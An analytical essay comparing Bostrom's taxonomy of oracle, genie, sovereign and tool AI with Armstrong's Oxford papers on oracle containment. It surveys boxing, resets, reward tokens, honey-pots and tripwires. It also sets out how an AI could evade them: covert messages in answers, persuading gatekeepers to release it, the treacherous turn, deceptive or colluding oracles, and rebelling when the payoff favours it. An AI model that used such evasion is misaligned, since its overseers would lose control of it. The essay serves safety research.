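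Armstrong insisted that people choose the sample at random and only after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can recognise a test question may behave well just for the test. He also restricted the method to questions that humans could solve, given time. Bostrom calls the sampling method a "bulk discount" and explains Armstrong's restriction by noting that a deceptive oracle may tell the truth only where it expects that somebody could check.

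He then suggests showing the oracle a supposedly safe AI design and asking whether it can find a serious flaw and explain it in twenty words or less. One of Yudkowsky's commenters had proposed something similar in 2008, but only for an oracle that was already friendly. Bostrom thinks even an untrustworthy oracle could give a valuable hint, as long as people ask few such questions and don't read too much of each answer.

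Armstrong and Bostrom also both want to set several oracles against one another. In Armstrong's version, the operators put the same question to slightly different oracles that can't communicate, so a lie goes undetected only if all the oracles happen to choose it. Bostrom adds a simple mechanism that compares the answers and shows them to people only if they all agree. He hopes the truth will be a Schelling point, the game theory term for a choice that people tend to converge on when they can't talk to each other. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. Since a question has many possible false answers but only one true one, oracles that can't coordinate may all settle on the truth.

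To see how much this could help, suppose that *n* oracles have all decided to lie, and that each picks at random from *k* equally attractive lies. The chance that they all pick the same one is

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-1}$$

For three oracles and 100 possible lies, that is 1 in 10,000. But a yes/no question has only one possible lie, so *k* is 1 and the liars always agree. Bostrom says in an endnote that the method suits oracles better than genies because a well-formulated question has few suitable answers. Having few answers makes honest machines easier to compare, but it also makes it easier for dishonest ones to give the same answer.

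With yes/no questions, the check depends on the oracles having goals that lead them to push people in different directions. Armstrong explicitly asked for this, and thought the method would work best if the oracles had different motivations and didn't know each other's. Bostrom asks only for slightly different code and information, and for hiding some details of each machine from the rest, so Armstrong's earlier treatment is more careful on this point. Bostrom does concede, in another endnote, that review by several oracles fails if they all share a fault, for instance if their makers gave them the same definition of an acceptable solution.

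### The person who asks

Armstrong gives misuse by the operator half a sentence in his solo paper. He writes that owners could use an oracle in "selfish or destructive ways", and that its answers might be dangerous in themselves, citing a 2009 paper by Bostrom on harmful knowledge. He then turns to whether the machine is a risk. So the earlier Oxford work was already drawing on Bostrom on this subject.

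The book gives much more weight to the risk of people misusing an oracle. An oracle that can redesign a battery can presumably redesign a weapon, and Bostrom thinks it could give its operator enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. The designers might make it accept questions only from an approved authority, but that authority could become corrupt or be blackmailed. The oracle could also be dangerous to the person using it. Bostrom therefore thinks an important part of the design is setting rules for who asks what, in which order, and who hears the answers.

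One of his variants is an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that its answer would lead to a disaster, roughly defined. To make such predictions, the oracle has to model how people will react to its answers, and it would need the same model to manipulate them. He doesn't discuss this obvious drawback.

### Genies and sovereigns

With a genie, the manufacturer would order the cheap battery instead of asking about it. The genie would find a design, build the production line and then wait for its next command. Because this requires the genie to act in the physical world, its makers lose most of the benefit of boxing, which means confining a system physically and restricting what information gets in or out. Bostrom considers a genie that can build things only inside a sealed space, perhaps with explosives in the walls. He doubts that such a space would hold a superintelligence with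 versatile tools and a supply of materials. Even if it did, the manufacturer would gain only some speed and convenience over asking an oracle for a blueprint, which its own engineers could inspect first.

A genie also has to interpret commands as its owner intends. One that took "as cheap as possible" literally might leave out whatever stops the battery from catching fire. Bostrom thinks a literal-minded superintelligence might well kill its user and everybody else on the first command. He wants a "super-butler" that looks for the reasonable reading of an order and is motivated to follow that reading.

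But a genie that served like such a butler would be nearly a sovereign. Bostrom imagines a sovereign whose only goal is to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given if they had built a genie instead. It would guess the commands, ask when it was unsure, and so behave much like a genie. If a superintelligent genie can predict the next command, it's not clear what anyone gains by making it wait to be told.

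Bostrom thinks that being able to tell a genie to stop protects people only against the milder failures. If carrying out the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore an order to stop. Even if its makers had somehow made it incapable of disobeying a new order, it could still prevent anyone from giving one.

A preview seems more promising, since the genie could describe the likely results of a command and ask for confirmation. Bostrom replies that a sovereign could do the same, so previews don't distinguish the two. Grace doubts that previews would help much in either case. A short summary can't cover everything about the future, so the machine has to choose what to mention. It will mention a result that would horrify you only if it already suspects that you might object. If it is wrong about your values without knowing where, the preview may look fine. She adds that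 frequent human checks could make a genie too slow to compete with machines that act without them.

The castes can also imitate one another. A genie that receives only questions is in effect an oracle, and an oracle can give step-by-step instructions for anything a genie would do. It could even write the program for a genie. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers doesn't prevent this, because its users could get a million-bit program by asking a million questions, each about whether a particular bit is a zero.

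Bostrom concludes that the castes ultimately make the same things possible but allow people to take different precautions. An oracle's makers can box it and can also use what he calls domesticity, which means giving a system narrow goals so that it aims to have little effect on the world. Both are harder to apply to a genie. A sovereign's makers can use neither, so they depend on having given it the right goals. With a general mandate to make energy cheap, it might develop the battery before anyone asked, or decide that batteries were a mistake and rebuild the electricity grid. The chapter's main addition to the Oxford papers is its use of the three types as a guide to which safeguards suit which machine.

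### Karnofsky's tool

The fourth type, the tool, came from outside Oxford. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the idea first appeared in July 2011, when Karnofsky discussed a conversation he had had that May with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. The same page dates the longer essay to May 2013, but this must be a mistake, since LessWrong's readers were already arguing about tools and agents in May 2012. They reposted the relevant part of the essay as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

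Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best. If you don't like the route, you ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick you into taking the first. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) he wrote the idea out as a short program. It works out from the user's request a function *U* for scoring outcomes, uses a fixed body of data *D* to predict the outcome *f(a, D)* of each possible action *a*, and finds the one with the highest score:

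$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

An agent would do the same up to this point, but it would then carry out *a*\*, while the tool reports *a*\* along with its likely effects and some alternatives. For the battery, the tool would list several designs with their predicted costs and let the engineers choose. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software worked this way or could easily be made to, and that people should expect the same of general AI unless someone gave a reason not to.

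Karnofsky insisted that the tool was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents in a box or agents with a carefully designed wish to be helpful, and the tool had no wishes. He complained that the 2012 Oracle AI paper took for granted an "agent trapped in a box". This is only partly fair, because the paper doesn't assume that an oracle maximises a utility function, though much of it is about what the oracle might want and how to stop it. He did recognise something like his tool in the 2008 comments under "Dreams of Friendliness", in remarks by Denis Bider and Shane Legg (the "Shane" who had compared his machine to a file compressor), but he thought that discussion had settled nothing.

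One objection was that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. A tool might even improve its own design, as long as the process ended after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

Yudkowsky answered later in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which puts it back in the first caste, oracles. He argued that its safety depended on English phrases such as "show the user a plan", and that somebody would have to turn those phrases into mathematics. He did not claim that the design was bad.

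Much of his argument is about the steps the short program leaves out. No machine can score every possible action, so it has to search, and what it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on *U*. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard search can be. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, yet by his account it took researchers thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. To do better than people on such problems, a planner would have to invent its own new algorithms.

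Reporting the result is difficult too. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, nobody may be able to follow the reasons. And once the program starts choosing its explanations for their effect on the listener, it has an incentive to influence people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

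Another reply on LessWrong, *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a machine for a plan to prevent human suffering. The machine produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure every disease. A person who saw both would reject the first at once, and this chance to reject a bad plan is the real attraction of a tool. But the person needs a summary that makes the killing plain, and real plans may be much longer, with flaws that are harder to spot.

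Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A car applies stability control without its driver's approval, and a trading program places orders without having each one approved. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they interact with.

### Bostrom's argument about search

Bostrom treats the tool as a separate caste but reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. He first examines the suggestion to build software that "simply does what it is programmed to do". In one sense all software does this, including a hostile sovereign. If the phrase means that software does what its programmers intended, ordinary programs constantly fail to do so. We survive their failures because the programs are weak, which doesn't show that we would survive the failure of a powerful one. A large collection of narrow programs could not replace a general one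 either, because the economy contains too many tasks and they keep changing.

He then takes up the better version of the idea, a general intelligence that has no more goals of its own than a spreadsheet does. Programmers can write a spreadsheet because they know every step of the calculation. For a task that nobody knows how to do, they can instead define what counts as success and let the machine search for a solution that meets the definition. Bostrom accepts that existing programs of this kind are harmless tools. He expects trouble when the search becomes powerful and general, and he sees two places where that trouble could start.

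The solution itself may be one that nobody wanted. Suppose the manufacturer's tool looks for any battery below a certain price and above a certain capacity. The criteria don't include crash safety, so the cheapest design that qualifies may explode in a crash. The tool only displays the design, but if the manufacturer builds it without noticing the danger, the result is the same as if the tool had built it.

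The search may also go wrong while it is running. A sophisticated program will plan how to search, including which designs to try first and how to use its computing power. If it looks for the plan most likely to succeed, it may find one that begins by acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it, even though nobody gave it those aims.

Bostrom supports this with odd results from evolutionary search, in which a program varies designs at random and keeps the ones that score best. One search produced a circuit that could distinguish two frequencies without a clock, a part that engineers thought necessary. The researchers estimated that the circuit was between ten and a hundred times smaller than a human design. Some of its essential components weren't connected to the input or output. Another search, for an oscillator without a capacitor, produced a circuit that used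 the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial and picked up the signal from nearby personal computers.

He also cites a case in which researchers bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles had fewer young and took longer to mature, but they also ate each other more.

These examples are good evidence that a search can satisfy its definition in ways its designers didn't foresee. They are weaker evidence that a search could produce the hostile plan, since neither the circuits nor the beetles planned anything, and Bostrom himself says present methods are far too weak to produce such a plan. The radio example does support his argument in one respect, because it shows a search using a connection to the outside world that its designers didn't know about.

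Even if Karnofsky's tool never takes the final action, it carries out a long series of calculation steps without human approval. Whether those steps can affect anything outside the machine depends on what it is connected to. A tool with powerful internal planning would therefore need some of the containment measures that the Oxford papers proposed for oracles, which is roughly what Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

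Bostrom suggests that if agent-like behaviour may appear by accident, it may be better to build an agent on purpose and keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that people know where to look for its goals. This assumes that designers will be able to separate the two cleanly in a superintelligence. A system that learned its behaviour from examples might not have a readable list of values, and it would then be no more transparent than the tool.

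### Which type is safest?

Bostrom gathers the castes into a long table near the end of the chapter, which comes down to roughly this:

| Caste | Variants | Boxing | Domesticity | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | One subject only; yes/no only; refuses answers that lead to disaster; several that check each other | Fully applicable | Fully applicable | Less need to understand human intentions | Great power for the operator; little protection against foolish use |
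| Genie | Follows the spirit of commands more or less closely; one field only; previews; refuses disastrous commands | Partly, if it works in a limited space | Partly | Can work in stages, with a review at each | Same power for the operator; more need to understand intentions |
| Sovereign | Many possible goals; previews that a sponsor approves | Inapplicable | Mostly inapplicable | Operator can't hijack it once it is running | Great need to understand intentions; makers must get it right first time |
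| Tool | None listed | Perhaps, depending on the design | Not listed | No goals by design | Search may find dangerous solutions or dangerous plans |

Bostrom says that if control of the machine were all that mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie and a genie safer than a sovereign. He counts the ease of controlling an oracle as a reason for building one first. So far he agrees with the Oxford papers. Armstrong concludes in his solo paper that researchers working on highly intelligent AI have good reason to aim for oracles.

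The book does not make that recommendation. Bostrom calls the genie a compromise that may share the disadvantages of both the oracle and the sovereign, and says the tool's safety may be "illusory", but he declines to rank the oracle above the sovereign and asks for further research. A corrupt or foolish operator could misuse an oracle, whereas a sovereign could resist such people. A sovereign might also be given a goal such as doing whatever is fairest. Rival groups might accept this more readily than an oracle controlled by one group, because nobody would know in advance whom the sovereign would favour. Bostrom also sees an argument against giving a machine any goal that differs from what people ultimately want, such as giving correct answers.

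The disagreement arises mostly because Bostrom later asked a wider question. "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) asked how dangerous an oracle would be and how to contain it, and mentioned bad owners in passing. Bostrom asked which type of system would leave the world safest, counting the danger from the people who control it. But he compares an oracle in bad hands with a well-designed sovereign. He concedes in his table that a sovereign could also give its sponsor great power, and a selfish sponsor could give it selfish goals. A sovereign's protection against corrupt operators is worth having only if its makers chose good goals and wrote them correctly the first time, with no box to fall back on. Someone who doubts that they would manage this has good reason to prefer the oracle, as Armstrong did.

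## Capability control, method by method

In the 2012 Oracle AI paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sorted their methods into three groups: capability control, motivational control, and checks and balances, which are meant to catch the oracle misbehaving. Armstrong kept these groups in his solo paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Bostrom's book has only two groups, so he had to find another place for the methods in the third.

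| Method | Group in the Oxford papers | Place in the book | Changed group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical confinement | Capability control | Capability control (boxing) | No |
| Narrow answers | Capability control | Capability control (boxing) | No |
| Limits on input | Capability control in the solo paper; no heading in the joint one | Capability control (stunting) | No |
| Nested virtual worlds | Capability control | Nearest match is "anthropic capture", under capability control (incentives) | No, but it works differently |
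| Resets between questions | Capability control | Chapter 10, together with a one-question goal | In part |
| Rewards | Motivational control, as training | Capability control (incentives), as payment | Yes |
| Honey-pots | Checks and balances | Capability control (tripwires) | Yes |
| Random checks of answers | Checks and balances | Chapter 10, outside both families | Yes |
| Several oracles compared | Checks and balances | Chapter 10, as capability control for oracles | Yes |
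| Rules and utility functions | Motivational control | Motivation selection | No |

Bostrom reserves motivation selection for methods that set a system's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Fines and rewards don't change those goals. They only prevent the system from betraying its makers and getting away with it, so he counts incentives as capability control. A monitor wired to an off switch also limits what the system can get away with. With this division, he no longer needed a third group of methods.

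Armstrong had already noticed that his groups overlapped, since checks also affect the oracle's motivation: the risk of getting caught gives it a reason to behave. Bostrom separates the two effects by asking whether the machine has to know about the arrangement. His incentive methods depend on that knowledge, much as a speed camera with a warning sign slows down drivers who have read the sign. His tripwires can work without it, like a hidden camera that catches drivers who don't know it is there.

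Others divided the subject in much the same way. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished internal constraints on an AI's design and values from external constraints on its contact with us. Sotala and Yampolskiy also separated external constraints from internal design, and added a third category for what society might do. The two-way split alone is therefore poor evidence of who influenced Bostrom. The name "capability control" is better evidence, since it passed unchanged from the joint paper into the book. Chalmers also classed limits on a machine's mental abilities as internal constraints, whereas Bostrom groups them with boxing under capability control.

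### Walls and wires

Armstrong's box is a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, containing either inert gas or a vacuum. The oracle inside has no limbs and as few moving parts as possible, so that it can't start manufacturing things. Developers might surround the cage with high explosives, station someone willing to detonate them, and bury it all in a concrete bunker. Armstrong trusts simple precautions more than sophisticated ones, because a superintelligence might outwit an advanced electronic lock but can't break down a wall without limbs.

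Bostrom's box is much the same, down to the metal mesh. His addition is a warning about how easily builders could have forgotten the mesh. It seems obvious that a machine without arms can't affect anything outside, but a computer gives off radio waves as it works. In 1975 a hobbyist wrote a program for the Altair 8800, an early home computer, that played music through a transistor radio held nearby. A cage deals with this once somebody has pointed it out, and Bostrom wonders how many similar oversights remain. In a note he suggests a rule for people who keep discovering them. If you have been certain *N* times that a system was now safe, and were wrong every time, then next time

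$$P(\text{safe}) \le \frac{1}{N+1}$$

After four such surprises, Bostrom's rule allows at most 20% confidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for judging chances from a track record, gives a slightly lower figure of 1/(*N* + 2), where *N* is the number of surprises, or about 17%. Neither formula accounts for what the builders learned from their mistakes. I read Bostrom's rule as advice about overconfidence, since it is too crude to estimate the safety of a particular machine.

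Bostrom likes physical confinement mainly because it is easy and rarely backfires. It suits almost any kind of AI, including kinds designed without safety in mind, and it combines well with other methods. But it makes the system less useful and may make its owners complacent. Armstrong similarly concludes that every project should confine its AI but not rely on confinement. He adds that people already understand physical security so well that further research on it would gain little, and he would prefer research on the AI's motivation.

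### The size of an answer

The second half of boxing restricts what information comes out. A choice among Armstrong's three replies carries at most 1.58 bits, and a probability given to three digits carries at most about 9.97. A reply that everybody expects carries less, but an oracle with a hidden message could choose its replies to reach these limits, so a cautious operator should plan for the maximum.

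To send a 1,000-bit message, roughly one long sentence, the oracle would need at least 631 three-way replies but only 101 probabilities. An operator who resets the machine after ten questions would limit it to about 16 bits with three-way replies, or about 100 with probabilities.

Armstrong concedes that this limits a message's length but not its effects. If a government asks whether its rival would back down in a crisis, a truthful "yes" carries less than two bits but could still start a war. An oracle might also steer human development over the years through its answers, without hiding any message in them. Bostrom also wants a slow text-only link, so that the AI can't influence people with voices or pictures. He doesn't expect much from this. He points out in a note that books have changed people's lives through text alone, even though they can't respond to their readers.

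### The gatekeeper

Someone has to read the AI's answers, and that person might be persuaded to open the box. The best-known evidence comes from Yudkowsky rather than Oxford. *AI-Box Experiments*, his 2002 mailing-list message, describes a game that starts with a disagreement between two people. One thinks that a mind faster and better than ours could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. The other thinks there is no chance of that, because he can always say no. They test this in a private chat channel, where the first person plays the AI for at least two hours and promises to pay the second $10 if he fails to talk his way out.

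After two games, Yudkowsky published rules that he said he had followed in both. The gatekeeper may not wait out the time by turning away from the screen and listening to classical music. The AI player can't lose early unless he concedes, and he wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to let him out.

Armstrong and Bostrom both cite the eventual result of three releases in five games. This is nearly worthless as a measure of how often people give in, because with so few games the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The stakes were trivial, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so readers can't tell what persuaded anybody. Some people suspected the results were faked. But the original dispute was about whether somebody determined to say no could be persuaded at all, and a single release is enough to show that, if you accept the reports.

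Bostrom admits that real guards might be much more determined than people playing a game for $10, but he answers that a superintelligence can do whatever a clever human can, and might succeed where the human would fail. Armstrong relies on the games more than Bostrom does, using them to introduce his whole discussion of oracles. He follows them with his super-committee of networked copies, which matters more to his argument than the five games do.

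### A world with no leaks

Chalmers had described an arrangement in which nobody talked to the machine at all, in a talk that a blogger wrote up in October 2009 as *the leakproof singularity*. He thought simulated evolution was the most likely way to build intelligence beyond the human level, and that people could run it inside a virtual world that they created and watched. One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people out of the simulation they have been living in.

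Chalmers criticized his own idea in the 2010 paper. People have to observe the virtual world, or there is no point in creating it, and as soon as they do, information leaks out and affects them. They can also decide to let the systems out. To have any hope, they would need to stop information from leaking in as well, which means never talking to the systems and removing every hint that the virtual world has a designer. He thought a leakproof world was unattainable for a superintelligence. He still recommended virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, since even an imperfect version should be safer than giving them robot bodies.

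Bostrom repeats the point about observation, citing Chalmers, and extends it to anything people might examine afterwards, including power consumption and memory use. An AI that expects people to study such traces could arrange its behaviour to influence those people, so even a machine that sends no messages isn't fully sealed off if people observe it.

Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about what to do with the observations. Chalmers hoped that people could watch the systems in many environments, decide which ones were benign, and then give those access to our world. Bostrom thinks this fails against a machine that can plan, because it may behave well while it is weak to get released, then stop once it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. He calls this pattern the treacherous turn. He still gives behavioural tests a supporting role because they can prove that something is wrong with a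 boxed system, though passing them is very little evidence that it is safe.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up the problem from Chalmers. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) sought to formalise what he called the AI confinement problem, reviewed existing solutions and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from superintelligence while people enjoyed some of the benefits. The publisher's page, *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012), dates the article to January 2012 and lists "AI-Box" and "Oracle AI" among its keywords. Confinement therefore already had a small literature when the joint Oxford paper came out later that year.

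An oracle can't meet the half of Chalmers's ideal that forbids information from going in. It receives questions from people, and it can't answer most of them without knowing a good deal about the world. Anyone who wants an oracle must therefore accept that information will go in, and concentrate on what comes out.

### Incentives and the balance of power

Bostrom's second method leaves the system able to misbehave but tries to make good behaviour more advantageous. He imagines a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation and tries to shape its goals by writing its bylaws and picking its board. Even if that fails, the foundation must obey the law to avoid being fined or closed, and must treat its employees decently to keep them. Perhaps a superintelligence would face similar pressure from other powerful agents.

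This is close to the idea of Sandberg's 2001 talk, which Armstrong calls underdeveloped in his solo paper and leaves out of his three groups. Bostrom includes it in the scheme as social integration, but he doesn't trust it because laws and markets can't restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. If progress is fast, the first project to succeed may have such a lead. Somebody might have to synchronise several projects deliberately to keep them level.

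Bostrom has a further objection, which the 2008 argument about coalitions of AIs had not addressed. Even if the balance among the AIs holds and none takes over, each still controls some share of the world's resources and will spend it on whatever goal it happens to have. Nobody would die, but the resources would be wasted, as a billionaire's money would be if she let a random word generator choose her foundation's mission.

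Hanson argued in 2009 that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers answered that an AI far more powerful than us would have little reason to obey our laws, and that laws made by AIs might protect us no better than ours protect ants. I find this convincing if the gap in power is very large, but the argument is much weaker for the early period, when AIs might still need human customers and courts.

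### Rewards as training, rewards as wages

The project can also reward the AI itself. The Oxford papers class this as motivational control, because the rewards are meant to form the machine's goals. Armstrong discusses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The program can learn concepts that nobody knows how to define, and it may follow the spirit of a rule where a programmer could only have written down the letter. But the trainers can't easily see what it has learned, and the meaning of a concept may change for the machine when it finishes training and takes on a new role. Training by reward also teaches the machine to study and influence the people who give the rewards.

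The joint paper mentions encrypted reward signals, which would make it harder for a machine to forge its own rewards. Bostrom's version is the "cryptographic reward token", which he credits to Carl Shulman in a note. Before building the AI, its makers generate secret keys, and they design the AI to want those keys. They store the keys somewhere safe, hand them over at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them. Because the AI wants the keys themselves, it gains nothing by fooling itself into believing that it has one.

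In this scheme, the AI receives tokens for its work, but they motivate it only if it has already been built to want them. The scheme therefore depends on successful motivation selection. Bostrom says he is combining capability control with motivation selection here, though his summary table lists the tokens under capability control alone.

He also gives numbers, and they are tighter than they look. The AI's utility has a ceiling, which we can set at 1. The first token supplies 99% of it, the second supplies 99% of what is left, and so on. Cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, while rebelling carries at least a 2% risk. To make things as hard as possible for the scheme, suppose that a cooperative AI will only ever get one token. A rebel gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Then

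$$EU(\text{cooperate}) > 0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$$

$$EU(\text{rebel}) \le 0.98 \times 1 = 0.98$$

Cooperating has the higher expected utility by one part in ten thousand. If the cooperative AI keeps receiving tokens on the same terms, its expected utility rises to about 0.99 and the gap widens to one percentage point. This works because the first token is so valuable that the AI already expects 99% of everything it could want, which leaves it hardly any reason to gamble on a long-term plan.

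A margin of one percentage point is still small. The AI has to believe that its makers will reward it, but they might go bankrupt, change their minds or fail to notice good work. If it puts the chance of any of these at 5%, cooperation is worth less than 0.95, and it should rebel if it thinks it has a 98% chance of taking the keys. Bostrom raises this objection himself. He also points out that the operators must be able to tell whether the AI's work was good for them before they reward it, a problem that no choice of numbers can fix.

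### Virtual worlds and anthropic capture

Armstrong's solo paper includes "fake levels of reality" among its extra precautions. The operators create these by running the oracle on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine. He thinks they are useful if the oracle is a highly technical entity that people ask highly technical questions. He doesn't say why, but presumably an oracle that only works on equations has fewer chances to learn what the real world is like, so it is less likely to recognize a fake.

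In a boxed passage in the ninth chapter, Bostrom describes anthropic capture, which doesn't require anyone to build a virtual world. It starts from the simulation argument, which he published in 2003. An advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulations, and their inhabitants might be unable to tell that they were in one. An early superintelligence, still using only a fraction of one planet's resources, would take less computing power to simulate than one that had spread across galaxies. If some advanced civilisations run such simulations, there could be far more simulated early superintelligences than real ones. A real one that follows this reasoning should therefore take seriously the possibility that it is simulated.

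Whether that changes the AI's behaviour depends on its goals. Suppose an AI values every additional paperclip equally, and could make 10³⁰ of them by taking over the real world or a million by cooperating, whether its world is real or simulated. Even if it is 99% sure that its world is a simulation, rebelling has an expected yield of 10²⁸ paperclips. It will act as though its world were real, because its choice has little effect on the number of paperclips if the world is simulated.

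Now take an AI with a small goal that it can fully achieve, such as getting a few reward tokens. Let *s* be its probability that it is in a simulation, and suppose it expects the simulators to reward cooperation and punish rebellion. In the real world rebellion is certain to achieve the goal, and cooperation has a 90% chance. Then

$$EU(\text{cooperate}) = s + 0.9\,(1-s), \qquad EU(\text{rebel}) = 1-s$$

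and cooperation is better whenever *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that could take over the world might decline to do so out of respect for a simulator who doesn't exist.

Bostrom's argument works only if the AI believes that cooperation is rewarded in most of the simulated worlds that match what it sees. This condition is the argument's weak point. He gives no strong reason why the AI would believe this, and simulators might have any number of purposes, including seeing what happens when an AI rebels. He calls such considerations esoteric and says that nobody has fully analysed them, so it would be unfair to read the passage as a proposal ready for use.

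Chalmers wanted to hide every sign that the virtual world had a designer, since a system that guessed the truth might look for a way out. Bostrom's anthropic capture, by contrast, works only on a system that suspects a designer. Armstrong's nested machines are closer to Chalmers's plan, because they are meant to contain the oracle whether or not it has an opinion about who is watching. So although the book and the Oxford papers both use simulated worlds to control an AI, anthropic capture is a new idea in the book, and its obvious ancestor is Bostrom's own work on simulation.

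### Stunting

Bostrom's third method is to make the system less able by running it on slow hardware, giving it too little memory or restricting what it knows. Chalmers had already thought that slow hardware might be no bad thing, because it limits how fast a virtual world can run and therefore how far the systems inside it could improve themselves. If those systems had undesirable properties, he suggested slowing the simulation's clock while people worked on other designs. He didn't want to switch the simulation off, because the systems might be conscious and ending them would then be a form of genocide.

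Bostrom thinks stunting faces a dilemma. An AI that is stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself cleverer, while one that is stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software". The heavily stunted AI is safe, but it does not prevent another project from building the same system without the restrictions, perhaps only slightly later. He therefore treats stunting as an aid during development, where it could slow the growth of an AI's abilities and let its developers test it at several levels below full strength.

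In the book, Bostrom argues at greater length against limiting an AI's information, and Armstrong had already made much of the case. The joint paper has no heading for limits on input, though its detachable knowledge module would allow them. In his solo paper, Armstrong lists "throttling" the input last among the extra precautions. He argues that an oracle can deduce huge amounts from any question people ask it and, worse, that they can't know how much they have revealed.

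Armstrong explains this with Kolmogorov complexity, as he did the simplicity of a safe oracle. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. In practice, how much a reader learns from data depends on how well the reader can explain it, and a superintelligence will find better explanations than we can. It may see a pattern that reveals which instrument took a set of measurements, even if the measurements look like noise to us. To prove that the measurements reveal nothing, we would first have to find every such pattern. Armstrong makes an exception for certain closed situations, which might include the positions in a chess game.

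Bostrom's example is an AI that has seen only facts about peptide chemistry. It might infer from the choice of facts alone the state of human science, the instruments available to chemists, and something about the minds and societies that designed them. It could also learn from its own source code and circuitry. It might even start with only a preference for simple laws of physics and work out what sort of planets, life and societies those laws would produce. Bostrom refers in a note here to the Solomonoff prior, which assigns higher probabilities to worlds with shorter descriptions. Armstrong cites the same work by Ray Solomonoff for his own argument.

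I think Armstrong's argument is stronger. Bostrom's depends on the AI being capable of almost miraculous feats of deduction, and he says only that it might be. Armstrong's depends on the much weaker claim that people can't measure what they are revealing. That is enough to rule out limited data as a main safeguard, however well the AI can deduce things.

### Forgetting

Resetting the oracle after each question limits its memory, so it would have fitted naturally under stunting. The joint paper credits the suggestion to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. Armstrong ranks it the most useful of the extra precautions. Bostrom puts it a chapter later in the book, alongside the one-question goal, and doesn't mention Ord there.

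The move makes some sense, because the reset serves a different purpose in each text. Armstrong's oracle might have almost any goal, and wiping its memory interrupts whatever it was planning. Bostrom's oracle has a goal that covers only the current question, so the reset is mainly a way for the operators to ask another. If that goal fails, though, the operators also need the reset to interrupt the oracle's plans.

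A reset can't erase what has happened outside the machine. The operators remember yesterday's answers and may have built things or changed their plans because of them, and the wording of today's question may reflect all this. I still agree with Armstrong's ranking, because resets are easy to do and, unlike limits on input, don't require anyone to judge what a piece of information reveals.

### Tripwires and honey-pots

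A tripwire is a test or monitor that shuts the system down when it detects signs of danger. Armstrong's nearest equivalent is the honey-pot, a computer security term for a tempting target that exists only to catch intruders. The operators put something the oracle would value highly, such as extra computing resources or the answer it is looking for, in a place it is forbidden to enter, and watch whether it goes in.

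Bostrom also recommends honey-pots, and his joke about them resembles Armstrong's. Armstrong compares the test to the Garden of Eden, where the apple was a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve were dumb. If they had been smarter than God, they would have avoided such an obvious trap. Bostrom's example is a fake internet connection that leads to a shutdown switch, and he calls it the "Ethernet port of Eden". The two could easily have borrowed the word "honey-pot" separately from computer security, but they are much less likely to have thought of Eden separately. The ninth chapter and Armstrong's paper must share a source here, though it may have been a conversation at the institute rather than either text.

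Armstrong and Bostrom also agree about when honey-pots stop working. Armstrong considers them important for detecting betrayal during early development but nearly useless once the oracle is superintelligent. Bostrom calls tripwires important in the development phase, but doubts that people could ever be sure of one if a superintelligence had an interest in subverting it.

His own contribution is to treat the honey-pot as one member of a larger class. He sorts tripwires by what they monitor:

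- Behaviour: detectors around the box look for attempts to get out or to use forbidden resources.
- Ability: frequent automatic tests measure the AI's skills, and pause it if it improves unexpectedly fast or comes close to a dangerous level.
- Content: monitors look inside the AI for suspicious activity, such as a change in how it represents its final goals.

The ability test is the most practical of these, since it doesn't require the AI to do anything wrong first. Monitoring content is the most ambitious. Bostrom imagines scanning the machine's thoughts for the moment it first decides to hide its intentions. That first thought would be unguarded, because the machine could not have concealed it before having it. But the machine might hide the evidence immediately afterwards, so he wants the scan to run continuously and a "flight recorder" to keep a permanent log.

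Bostrom's content tripwire works only if people can interpret the AI's internal workings. He warns that some neural networks store information in a form that doesn't match human concepts, and suggests this may be a reason to avoid building AI that way. Today's leading systems are nevertheless large neural networks, so the tripwire depends on researchers learning to interpret them, which he had hoped careful designers could avoid having to do.

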